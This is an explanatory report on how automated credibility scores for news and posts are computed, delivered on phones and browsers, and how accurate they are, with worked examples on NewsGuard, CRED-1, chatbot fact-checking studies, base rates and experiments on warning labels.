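# Governing automated credibility scores on consumer devices

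## What are automated credibility scores, and where do they appear on phones and computers?

An automated credibility score is a number, grade or short verdict that software calculates or delivers, indicating how far to trust something on a screen. Examples include a "15/100" beside a link to a news site, a red banner under a post, and a chatbot's reply that a rumour is false. The label is the icon, banner or note that the user sees. The scorer is the organisation, crowd (as with Community Notes on X) or computer model that produces the score. The rated party is the publisher, creator or speaker whose work is scored.

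Some services rate whole sources. NewsGuard, a New York company founded in 2018, grades news sites from 0 to 100. Others rate single items. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* lists the grades that human reviewers give to individual photographs, videos and posts. Others rate one claim at a time. *Verify as You Go* (Sallami and Aïmeur, 2026) presents Aletheia, a Chrome extension that labels a statement typed by the user as "real", "fake" or "not enough information" and gives a confidence figure from 0 to 100.

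A single grade for a website covers all its pages with little work, but it also applies to an unreliable site's accurate stories and a good newspaper's mistakes. A verdict on a specific claim is closer to what the reader wants to know, but the scorer has to find new evidence for each claim.

### Provenance marks, safety warnings and rankings

People often mistake three other things for credibility scores. The first is a provenance mark, which records where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes a standard called Content Credentials, which attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a photograph or video so that anyone can later check whether the file or the record has changed. C2PA says that provenance alone cannot show that content is "true, accurate or factual". In one of Meta's examples, somebody posts an authentic photograph as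 proof that a town came through an incident undamaged, but the photographer took it before the incident. A provenance check would confirm that the picture is genuine and might give the date, which a careful reader could use, but it would not mark the caption false.

Google's SynthID, an invisible watermark in AI-generated material, also helps identify how content was made, but not whether its message is true. According to Search Engine Journal, Google extended SynthID checks to Search in May 2026, with Chrome to follow, so that users can ask whether an image came from AI.

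Safety warnings cover threats to a user's device or money, such as malware, phishing and fake support lines. The sites that pose these threats hardly overlap with unreliable news sites. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) compiled an open list of 2,672 domains with known credibility problems and checked them all against Google Safe Browsing, the service behind Chrome's danger warnings, which flagged two. The median domain on the list was 14 years old, whereas the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, according to *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025). A filter that treats newly registered domains as suspect will therefore catch many scams but miss a long-established propaganda outlet.

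Recommendation ranking orders a feed or a page of search results without giving the user a verdict on any item. In the opinion piece *How Can You Trust the News?*, Battelle (2026) argues that the big platforms tune their systems for engagement and advertising sales, not truth. Even a ranking tuned for truth would differ from a score, because readers can disagree with a score of 15/100 but not with the ranking of an article they never saw. The two overlap when a company uses credibility scores to choose what people see, as NewsGuard now does in one of its products.

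### From the page to the label

In May 2026, NewsGuard upgraded its browser extension to work inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini (NewsGuard, 2026). In the company's example, a user asked ChatGPT about Ukrainian border crossings, and ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency. Next to the citation, the extension displayed TASS's score, 15 out of 100, with the advice to "proceed with maximum caution."

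The scorer had done its work beforehand. NewsGuard's journalists judge each site on nine criteria, and NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives the weights:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
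| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical information | 5 |

A site gets either all of a criterion's points or none, and a criterion that does not apply counts as a pass. With these weights, a site can score exactly 15 only by passing two of the nine criteria. Scores of 75 to 99 are labeled "generally credible", 60 to 74 "credible with exceptions", and below 60 "unreliable", with a stronger caution below 40.

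Under these weights, a site that failed only the first criterion, on false content, would score 78 and count as "generally credible". NewsGuard also lists that failure among the grounds for failing the second criterion, and failing both would lower the score to 60, still one step above "unreliable". A site with sound reporting that failed all four disclosure criteria (the last four rows) would score 75 and also count as generally credible. Because the score combines accuracy with professional conduct, it is not the probability that a story is true.

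Satire sites and platforms that mainly host users' unvetted posts get a written description but no score. Other scorers treat satire differently. Loth and colleagues, for example, start it at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, just above "unreliable" at 0.2.

Before publishing a score, NewsGuard asks for comment from any publisher that appears to fail a criterion. It prints relevant replies in its "Nutrition Label", the page of reasons and examples behind each score. Senior staff also check the score before publication, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the US Federal Trade Commission. The company says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with it. Publishers cannot control where a published score appears, however, and TASS had no say in the display of its score in a ChatGPT window.

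A device gatekeeper is the company that controls the operating system, browser or app store through which a score reaches users. Google decides which extensions the Chrome Web Store carries and what they may alter on a page. Apple and Google each decide whether NewsGuard's phone apps stay in their stores. Neither company helped produce the score of 15, but either could block the software that delivers it or build a rival score into its own software.

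Users must install the NewsGuard extension and pay $4.95 a month to see its labels. Hovering over the icon brings up a short description of the site and a link to the full reasons for its score. The icon used to be red for scores under 60 and green for the rest. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* explains that the exact score has replaced the colours, so a site scoring 58 no longer looks the same as one scoring 12.

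*FakeZero* (Essahli, Sarsar and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully automated research extension for Facebook and X. As the user scrolls, the extension copies each new post and passes up to 280 tokens of it (the word fragments a language model reads) to a small model inside the browser. If the model's confidence that the post is misinformation exceeds a set threshold, the extension puts a red banner under the post. Otherwise, it leaves the page unchanged. Nobody asks the post's author for comment, and because nothing leaves the browser, the author cannot find out that the banner appeared.

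### On the device or on a server

FakeZero runs its model on the user's machine to protect the user's privacy. A server-based tool gives someone else a record of what a person reads or doubts. Aletheia, for example, sends each claim a user enters to its developers' server, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft a search query, submits the query to Google and then has a language model judge the results. Sending one claim may not matter much, but a tool that scored every page this way would disclose the user's reading history.

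Scoring credibility on the device itself is now technically easy. The larger of Essahli and colleagues' two models takes up 67.6 megabytes and needs about a tenth of a second per post on an ordinary laptop. A browser extension can simply consult the CRED-1 list, a 145-kilobyte file.

A feature described as "on-device" may still do part of its work on a server. In Chrome's scam detection, Google's Gemini Nano model runs locally and extracts signals from a suspicious page, such as its apparent intent. For users who have opted into Enhanced Protection, Chrome sends those signals to Google's Safe Browsing service, which makes the final decision. Outsiders can check where data goes by monitoring network traffic. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026), which describes a security scanner that runs in the browser, logged every host the scanner contacted during a full session and found only the server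 holding the model and a public server supplying software components. Such checks are useful because, as Essahli and colleagues found, developers often described earlier extensions as running locally when they depended on a server.

Scores are easier to update on a server, where the operator can correct a mistake once for everybody. A list or model stored on the device starts to go out of date once it is installed. CRED-1's first version reflects its sources as of February 2026, so a site that has since reformed or changed hands keeps its old score until somebody releases a new file.

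Chrome keeps Gemini Nano from going out of date by replacing it automatically. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser downloads a new version in the background and switches to it while running. A web page cannot detect which version is installed, though a user can find it on an internal diagnostics page. In Ellis (2025), *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, a Google engineer told a developer that users will not know when an update has happened and cannot stay on an older model. Chrome also picks a larger or smaller variant according to the computer's graphics hardware. Two people could therefore get different scores for the same article on the same afternoon without knowing why.

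Outsiders can inspect a credibility model more easily when it runs on the device. A researcher who holds the model can test it on thousands of items without the provider's knowledge or permission, whereas a server shows only the answers its operator releases. This advantage lasts only while the model stays on the device, and a system can be open in one part but closed in another. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) presents a Chrome extension whose browser code is public but whose server code is in a private repository at the University of Sheffield. Commercial tools can be even less open. Sallami and Aïmeur found no technical documentation of how two extensions in Chrome's store, The Fact Checker and Media Bias Fact Check, reach their ratings.

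### What exists in late 2026

The most developed product is NewsGuard, which has a browser extension and apps for Apple and Android phones. Journalists write its ratings, so they are not automated scores in the strict sense. Software only displays them next to links in search results, social media feeds and chatbot answers. By February 2026 the ratings covered 38,742 news sources, 12,765 of them websites.

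The company's newer product, NewsGuard AI, is a $6-a-month chatbot launched in June that answers questions on the news from about 12,000 sources NewsGuard's journalists have rated reliable (NewsGuard, 2026). Users can also ask it to check a dubious claim or look up a site's score. It is a hybrid, because people choose the sources and maintain a catalogue of 64,000 debunked falsehoods, while an AI system writes the replies. NewsGuard excludes sources that score below 60, so the rating works as a filter and users see no label on them. The service reached France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the UK in September, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*.

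The small "truth score" apps do automate the judgement. Codebage's *TrueCheck*, an Android app, takes a link to a TikTok or X post, extracts the factual claims, searches the web and returns a "Truth Score" with its sources. Its store page includes a warning that verdicts "may be incomplete or wrong" and showed just over ten downloads after a June 2026 update. Evergreen Labs' *Credibility Analyzer*, a Chrome extension, rates a page or a selected passage from 1 to 10 with a one-sentence justification, drawing partly on a list that people curate. The user chooses which model does the scoring, either one from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI that runs on a server, or Gemini Nano, which runs on the device.

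General assistants reach far more people but don't display a score. Gemini in Chrome, for example, answers questions about the page a user has open. Google launched it on US desktops in September 2025 and in Britain in July 2026 (Dsilva, 2026, *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K*). Users can ask it whether an article is true and get a fully automated verdict, with no fixed scale or published criteria. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that assistants can do surprisingly well at this. However, users have to think to ask, and the article's publisher is never told the verdict.

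No major phone, browser or operating system shows a credibility score by default. The most direct evidence is for Chrome. *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features* (Torres, 2025) lists ten additions, including scam detection and help with compromised passwords, but none rates the reliability of what a page says. The closest feature in Google Search, "About this result", gives background on a source but leaves readers to judge its reliability. For Apple's, Microsoft's, Mozilla's and Samsung's products, the conclusion is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because NewsGuard would have every reason to advertise a default placement and in 2026 was still describing subscriptions, extensions and apps. In 2019 its founders announced talks with British internet providers about showing warnings to customers who had not installed anything.

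The technical obstacle to a default credibility score has largely gone. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* reports that Chrome has been downloading Gemini Nano to desktop computers since 2024, using up to four gigabytes, and *As We May Search* (2026) notes that Apple Intelligence also runs its models on the device. Credibility Analyzer already uses Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano to produce scores. Adding a crude default score would now take little more than a product decision, and it would give everybody a judgement that NewsGuard's subscribers currently choose and pay for. It would also raise the questions of who would control the score, what would happen when it was wrong, and who could challenge it, given that the publisher might never know it was there.

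## How is a score computed, and how often is it wrong?

Most credibility software either combines a website's record with a few technical facts about the site, or has a language model search for evidence about a claim and asks it for a verdict. How often either method misleads people depends on the quality of the scorer and on how much of the material it scores is false.

### Blending signals about a website

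CRED-1, the open list of unreliable domains, is the easiest scorer to take apart because its makers publish both the formula and the data. Loth and colleagues give each domain a score S between 0 and 1:

S = 0.50 × category + 0.15 × Iffy + 0.15 × fact-checks + 0.05 × traffic + 0.05 × age

The category is a number based on a label from a human-compiled list: fake is 0, conspiracy 0.1, unreliable 0.2, satire 0.3, mixed 0.5 and reliable 1. Iffy is a score from Iffy.news, an index that draws on the ratings of a reviewing site called Media Bias/Fact Check. The fact-check signal falls as fact-checkers publish more checks on a domain's claims. Traffic runs from 1 for the most visited site on the web to 0 for the millionth, and age rises to 1 at twenty years. If a signal is missing, its weight goes to the category. If Google Safe Browsing flags the domain as dangerous, the score cannot exceed 0.05.

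The printed formula has two errors. The weights add up to 0.90, so no site could score higher than that, yet Loth and colleagues report a top score of 0.962. They also print the fact-check signal as 1 − log10(claims)/1.7, which gives exactly 1 for a site with one checked claim, while their text gives 0.82. The formula gives 0.82 only with log10(claims + 1), which must be what they meant.

The data that Loth and colleagues released show the signals for each domain. For 100percentfedup.com, an American political site, the sum goes like this:

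| Signal | Entry in the file | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | "mixed" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.1000 |
| Iffy.news | low factual rating | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0150 |
| Fact-checks | none recorded, so the category value | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0300 |
| Traffic | rank 200,698 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 |
| Age | 14 years | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| Total | | | 0.90 | 0.1725 |

The total rounds to the published score of 0.173. On the project page, Loth and colleagues mark sites red up to 0.20, yellow up to 0.50, and green above that, so this site is red. Sites that aren't on the list, including the *New York Times*, are marked "unknown". Trackless Links, a Safari extension for iPhones and Macs, already shows users warnings drawn from this list.

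The weights in the table match the paper, but the values don't. By the paper's rules, "mixed" should count as 0.5, fourteen years as 0.7 and a rank of 200,698 as about 0.12. The difference can change a label. For example, The Advocate, an American LGBT magazine, has a score of 0.18 in the released file, which is red, but the paper's values give it 0.46 with the same traffic and age, which is yellow. Somebody changed a lookup table between the paper and the release, and a large part of the list changed category as a result. The "unreliable" category had 589 domains in the paper and now has 2,001 on the project page.

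For most of the list, the five signals mostly reflect one organisation's opinion. Three-quarters of the domains come from Iffy.news. For a domain found only there, Media Bias/Fact Check's rating decides the category and also underlies the Iffy score. If the domain has no fact-checks on record, as is the case for 97.5% of domains, the category also stands in for the fact-check signal. Media Bias/Fact Check's opinion then supplies 0.80 of the available 0.90. Another 632 domains, including The Advocate, rest on a media-literacy list that Melissa Zimdars first compiled in 2016.

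A site's score can rise when a fact-checker debunks one of its claims, even though the fact-check signal should be the most informative one. For a site in the "unreliable" category that no fact-checker has examined, this signal defaults to 0.2. If a fact-checker then debunks one of its claims, the signal jumps to 0.82 and the site's total score rises by 0.09. By the published formula, the site needs 22 checked claims before the signal drops below 0.2, and only three domains on the list have that many.

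The list is still useful, because most of the sites on it belong there and a red mark beside a known hoax site helps readers. But the decimals in the scores come from arithmetic on someone's earlier judgement, and they add little to it.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

The second method starts from a claim and needs no prior list. *RW-Post* (2026) describes an agent that first prompts a model to pick out up to three sentences in a post that need checking and up to three facts to look up. A second prompt turns these into Google queries, and the agent uses the results as evidence for its judgement. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) describes a method with fewer steps. For each post on X, it fetches related articles from a database of more than 50,000 news sources and passes them with the post to GPT-4o, which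 answers whether the post is misinformation.

The model only answers yes or no, so Bayiz and colleagues turn its answer into a score by treating it as a fixed block of votes and pooling it with the ratings that users have given to Community Notes on the same post. Suppose the block is worth ten votes, split nine to one in favour of the model's answer. If the model calls a post misleading and nobody has rated it, the post scores 0.1. If 90 people have also voted and 80 of them back the post, it scores 0.81. The model alone determines the score when nobody has voted, which is the case for most posts, and its block has the same weight whether the evidence was strong or weak.

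Many people already use this method. On X, a user can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, or Perplexity's bot under any post and ask whether it is true. The latest count in *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is 1,555,275 English-language requests of this kind between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of everything users asked the two bots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) classified 169,137 exchanges in many languages from spring 2025 and found that 17.8% asked for verification and that about three-quarters of users had called on Grok only once.

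The February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?* compares the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, a significant gap. A revised version from September, whose figures Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?*, uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With 188 posts, chance alone could move either figure by about seven points, so the 1.4-point gap is no evidence that the model was worse.

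The 59.3% figure is the average rate at which two human fact-checkers agreed, and a scorer could agree with them more often than that. If three fact-checkers split two to one on a post, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%, but a model that sided with the majority would agree with two of the three people, or 67%. Across all 188 posts, assuming all three people rated each one, a model that always found the majority view would agree with individual fact-checkers between 73% and 80% of the time. Grok-3 fell well short of that and disagreed with the fact-checkers about as often as they disagreed with each other.

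The low agreement between humans matters more for the idea of a credibility score than the model's figure does. If trained professionals reach the same verdict on the same post only six times in ten, then "accuracy" means agreement with whichever of them wrote the answer key. A scorer can look excellent when tested against one organisation's verdicts and mediocre against another's. Many of the disagreements between professionals are probably mild, with one choosing "misleading" and another "false". The two bots showed the same pattern. Their ratings matched 52.6% of the time, were opposite (true against false) 13.6% of the time, and fell in between for about a third of the posts.

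### Newer models

Grok-3 dates from early 2025 and xAI has since replaced it. Tests of later models are harder to boil down to one number.

Wack and Warren returned to X in January and February 2026 and sampled 47,899 verification requests to Grok. They had no human verdicts for comparison, so they gave 600 of the cases to a Perplexity model that searches the web. When that model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Both rates are well above the 52.6% from 2025, but the comparison favors Grok because it excludes "mixed" verdicts, on which the two models disagree most. Only 30.4% of Grok's replies named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches, so users had little to check the answers against.

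From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models. Just before publishing each fact check, its reporters asked the models a neutral question about the claim. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months. Three models accepted a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. Grok, ChatGPT and two of the Gemini models mistook an AI-generated picture of Earth for a real one from the Artemis II moon mission. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate cannot be calculated.

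Google objected that Full Fact had reached the models through developer channels and that some were out of date. When Google put the same claims to its public Gemini site, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But Full Fact had published its articles by then, and in its second round of questions several models corrected themselves by citing those articles. Google's retest may therefore have partly measured Gemini's ability to find and use Full Fact's work. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts and not the images themselves. That is a fair objection, although users who ask about a post will often paste the link.

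Much of the trouble comes from timing, because a system that retrieves evidence can only find what somebody has already written, and false stories spread fastest before anybody has checked them. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts on the same events. Once a human fact-check exists, the model mostly has to find and repeat it.

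Controlled tests give similar results. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already rated. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* explains that the models, working from memory, scored between 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts every grade of verdict equally. Guessing at random among PolitiFact's six grades would score about 0.17. The measure is harsh because it treats "mostly false" in place of "false" as completely wrong. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average, web search helped some models more than others, and giving the models selected evidence helped most.

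Two further results cover models from 2026, and both need some care. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that eleven leading chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time in January, compared with 35% in August 2025 and 18% a year before that (NewsGuard, 2025). The January round used only ten claims, and NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells human ratings as the remedy for bad chatbots. Particle News' *Study finds top AI models disagree on two-thirds of real-world fact checks* gives a second-hand account of a test by Lenz Research. Five systems (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Sonar Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro with and without search) rated 1,000 claims submitted by users on a four-step scale from true to false. All five agreed on 328 claims. On 343 they differed by two steps or more, so one system might call a claim "mostly true" and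 another "false".

The labs have released stronger models since, and error rates have probably fallen. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan to ask leading models the same questions every day and publish the results, including how much each model's answers change over time. This would give outsiders regular measurements, which a phone maker ought to want before putting verdicts on a lock screen.

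### When the model rates the newspaper

A developer who wants source scores without paying journalists can ask a language model to rate the sites. Yang and Menczer tried this with nine models, giving them little more than a domain name. The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched those of human experts. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) summarise the results in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, giving correlations of about 0.50 with the experts and 0.79 between the models, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

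The models also rated left-leaning outlets more highly, which Eldifrawi and colleagues attribute to a political lean in the models' training text. This is hard to confirm, because a gap between left and right could come from bias in the model or from a real difference in accuracy. For example, Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, but so did professional fact-checkers and politically mixed crowds in earlier work. To show that a model is biased, a tester has to compare equally accurate outlets and see whether the model still prefers one side, and deciding which outlets are equally accurate again depends on somebody's ratings.

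Larger models tended to decline to rate obscure sites they knew little about, while smaller models, the kind that fit on a phone, were more likely to rate them incorrectly. In CrediNet's *CrediBench Leaderboard*, a language model from 2025 correctly judged whether a domain was credible 52.8% of the time, and 54.4% with web search. Giving the same answer for every site would have scored 53.0%. A purpose-built model that combined a site's text with the pattern of links around it reached 83.6%, which still means it misclassified about one site in six.

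Eldifrawi and colleagues' system rates a site from its articles, without using its name or reputation. A language model checks each article for false claims, propaganda, bias and misleading headlines, and the system combines the results into a rating for the site. Recent articles count for more. An article from the site's latest year has a weight of 1, one from the year before has 1/2, and one from two years before has 1/3. A site with ten false articles from 2024 and ten sound ones from 2026 is therefore rated 75% sound. On 300 sites, the weighting raised accuracy on the factual rating from 90% to 95%. Accuracy here means agreement with the Media Bias/Fact Check rating, so the 95% measures how well the system imitates that one organisation.

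### What 95% accuracy means on a feed

Suppose a scorer is right 95% of the time on both true and false items, which is better than almost any result above. A phone runs it over 10,000 items, of which 200 are false. The scorer catches 190 of the false items and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 true items, or 490. The user sees 680 warnings, of which 190 (28%) are correct.

The scorer is working as intended. True items are so much more common than false ones that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the false items it catches, even though it catches nearly all of them. The proportion of items that are false, called the base rate, is 2% here. The actual base rate on any given phone is unknown, and it must vary a lot between someone who reads two newspapers and someone who gets most of their news from Telegram.

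The base rate is very different when people choose what to check. Wack and Warren found that Grok called 51.4% of posts true, among those that X users asked it about in early 2026 and on which it gave a clear verdict. If about half of the questioned posts are false, the same 95% scorer produces warnings that are correct 95% of the time. An assistant that answers when asked therefore has a much easier task than a label that appears by default on everything, and results from one are a poor guide to the other. Laboratory tests are closer to the assistant's case because their samples are roughly balanced. Bayiz and colleagues, for instance, checked their labels on PolitiFact claims drawn in nearly equal numbers from each grade, and Eldifrawi and colleagues used 100 sites each of low, medium and high credibility.

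An operator can reduce wrong warnings by raising the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the software puts up a label, but more false items will then go unlabeled. The middle row below is the example just given. The other two rows use invented but plausible error rates for the same scorer.

| Threshold | False items flagged | False items missed | True items flagged | Share of warnings that are correct |
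|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 198 | 2 | 1,470 | 12% |
| Middle | 190 | 10 | 490 | 28% |
| High | 140 | 60 | 98 | 59% |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom one wrongly flags 392 fewer honest items but lets 50 more false ones through. This helps publishers and hurts some readers, although false alarms also harm readers if they start ignoring the labels or distrusting good work, as the next section discusses. Any cut-off implies a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is. If a company thinks that wrongly flagging a true story does four times as much harm as missing a false one, it should flag only items that are more than 80% likely to be false. If it thinks the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. CRED-1's cut-off of 0.20 and NewsGuard's of 60 imply judgments of this kind, whether or not anyone calculated the trade-off.

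### Calibration

The sum only works if the scorer's numbers are real probabilities. A scorer is calibrated when the items it calls 80% likely to be true turn out to be true 80% of the time. Few scores on the market are designed to be calibrated. CRED-1's weighted opinions and NewsGuard's points are not probabilities, and a chatbot that replies "false" gives no number.

Calibration is also easy to lose. A model trained on data that are half false may learn, correctly for those data, that a certain pattern of wording means a 95% chance of falsehood. On a feed where one item in 50 is false, the same pattern means a 28% chance. The pattern is 19 times as likely on a false item as on a true one (95% against 5%), and the odds that any item on the feed is false are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 to 49, or 28%. A company that knows the base rate on its own platform can correct for this.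 One that ships a model trained on somebody else's data and never measures that rate will show users confidence figures that are far too high.

Bayiz and colleagues offer a useful way to score contested posts. They define a post's credibility as the probability that a randomly chosen human rater would say it was not misinformation. By that definition, a score of 0.6 on a post that divides fact-checkers is correct, and a firm "true" or "false" is an error even if half the experts would agree with it. In early 2026, Grok gave mixed verdicts on 20% of the posts it answered about and declined to judge 2.1%. Given how often fact-checkers disagreed in the 2025 sample, a well-calibrated bot would have hedged more.

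### Scoring the source or the story

A source score avoids some of these problems because people have time to examine a site and because a high proportion of the sites on a list of suspects are bad. But when it is shown next to a single story, the score reflects only the site's average credibility.

Good outlets publish false stories because reporters trust a lying official, misread a study or rush to be first. NewsGuard allows for this with a criterion on correcting errors. If 1% of an excellent newspaper's stories are wrong, a score of 100 beside each story is a sensible guide to the 99% that are right but misleads readers about the rest, where they most need a warning. Scoring whole sites can also wrongly flag true stories. Loth and colleagues warn that their list cannot pick out legitimate journalism on an otherwise unreliable domain, so a correct flood warning reprinted on a hoax site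 gets a red mark.

Software can also misreport a credible source. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches through Google in March and April 2026 and split the AI-written summaries at the top of the results into 98,020 claims. The pages cited in the summaries came from more credible sites than the ordinary search results did, but 11.0% of the claims had no support in the cited pages. About 4% of all claims conflicted with those pages, and about 7% concerned matters that the retrieved text didn't mention. The credibility of a summary's sources was almost unrelated to how faithfully it reported them, so a high credibility score next to such a citation wouldn't show whether the summary matched its source.

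Item scores cover more cases than source scores, with a lower base rate of falsehood, and have less evidence when a story is new. Combining the two is reasonable. A cautious system would set the starting odds from the source's record, then adjust them for the evidence on the particular claim. If 1% of a newspaper's stories are false, five out of six warnings from the 95% scorer in the example would be mistaken, so a warning would need corroboration. At a site where half of the stories are invented, one warning would be enough.

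### The same mistake on every phone

An error rate measures how many labels are wrong, but not whether the same items are mislabeled for everybody. If 1,000 people read an accurate article, each with a different scorer that is wrong 5% of the time independently of the others, about 50 see a false warning. This is a small problem for the publisher, and a reader who sees the warning will probably discover the mistake by asking a friend. If all 1,000 use the same model with the same error rate, the average number of false warnings across many articles doesn't change, but on any one article either everybody sees a warning or nobody does. A small publisher whose article is wrongly flagged then loses a day's audience, and a reader who checks a friend's phone sees the same false warning.

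Using models from different companies gives some protection against errors, but less than one might hope. Of the 33 items that models got wrong before Full Fact published its article, two or more of the five models made essentially the same mistake on 13, and in 12 of those the models came from different companies. The models Yang and Menczer tested agreed with one another about news sites far more than they agreed with experts. The 1,000 claims in the Lenz test show that verdicts on single claims vary more, so a second model is useful for checking a story but much less useful for judging a newspaper's reputation.

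A default on a phone or browser would remove even that much variety, because most users would have the one model that came with the device. The operator could then fix a mistake for everyone at once, if someone noticed it and knew whom to tell. But anyone who learned to fool the model could do so on every device that runs it.

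## Do credibility labels change what people believe, read and share?

A credibility score can help or harm readers only if they take notice of it. In survey experiments most people do, even when the score is wrong. The effect is much harder to find in ordinary browsing. A large trial that put NewsGuard's ratings into people's own browsers found almost no change in what they read.

### Warnings from fact-checkers

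Most of the research concerns warnings that professional fact-checkers attach to single posts. Martel and Rand's review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), concluded that these warnings reduce both belief and sharing, by amounts that depend on the label's design and the post. Maldita.es (2024), a Spanish fact-checking organisation with a stake in the answer, reports the review's ranges as reductions of 13% to 35% in belief and 25% to 46% in the intention to share.

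*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) reports 21 online experiments with 14,133 Americans. Each participant saw 12 to 36 news posts, some true and some false. A control group saw no labels, and the others saw warnings on most of the false posts. In ten experiments people judged accuracy, and in eleven they said whether they would share the post. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, as measured by an eight-item questionnaire, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

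These percentages are relative. If 30 people in 100 would believe a false headline without a label, a 27.6% reduction means about 22 would believe it with one. Among the most distrustful, about 26 would, so labels still reduce belief in that group, but by roughly half as much.

MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists five possible reasons why people who distrust fact-checkers still respond to their labels. They may accept a particular verdict while rejecting fact-checkers in general, or fear for their reputation if they share something marked false. The distrust they express may partly repeat a party line. They may think fact-checkers are competent but distrust how they choose which headlines to check. Or the warning may prompt them to look at the headline again and notice what is wrong with it. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

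Credibility labels don't always have an effect, and any benefit can fade. Zhang tested two of Twitter's warning labels on misinformation about immigration, and neither directly reduced the post's credibility or people's intention to share it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings helped at first, but readers' partisan bias later returned.

### What an unmarked headline implies

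Warnings also affect how much people believe posts that don't carry them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, explain this with a model of a reader who reasons correctly from what she sees. Suppose she thinks half the headlines in her feed are true, and that fact-checkers examine three-quarters of all headlines and never make a mistake. Of 100 headlines, the 50 true ones carry no warning. Of the 50 false ones, 37.5 get a warning and 12.5 don't. An unmarked headline is therefore true with probability 50/62.5, or 80%, so she should believe it more than she would without warnings. If she thinks fact-checkers examine only a tenth of headlines, the figure is 53%. The full model allows for fact-checkers' errors and leads to the same conclusion.

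They tested the prediction twice on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the twelve false headlines carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was then using. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines received an average accuracy rating of 0.220 in the control group. In the group that saw tags, the average was 0.187 for tagged false headlines and 0.229 for untagged ones. Both differences from the control group were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag.

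The second study used a red "FALSE" stamp that was hard to miss, and asked 1,568 people who share political content whether they would share each headline. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines. The figures are the percentages of headlines that people would consider sharing:

| Headline | No labels | Warnings only | Warnings and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
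| False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

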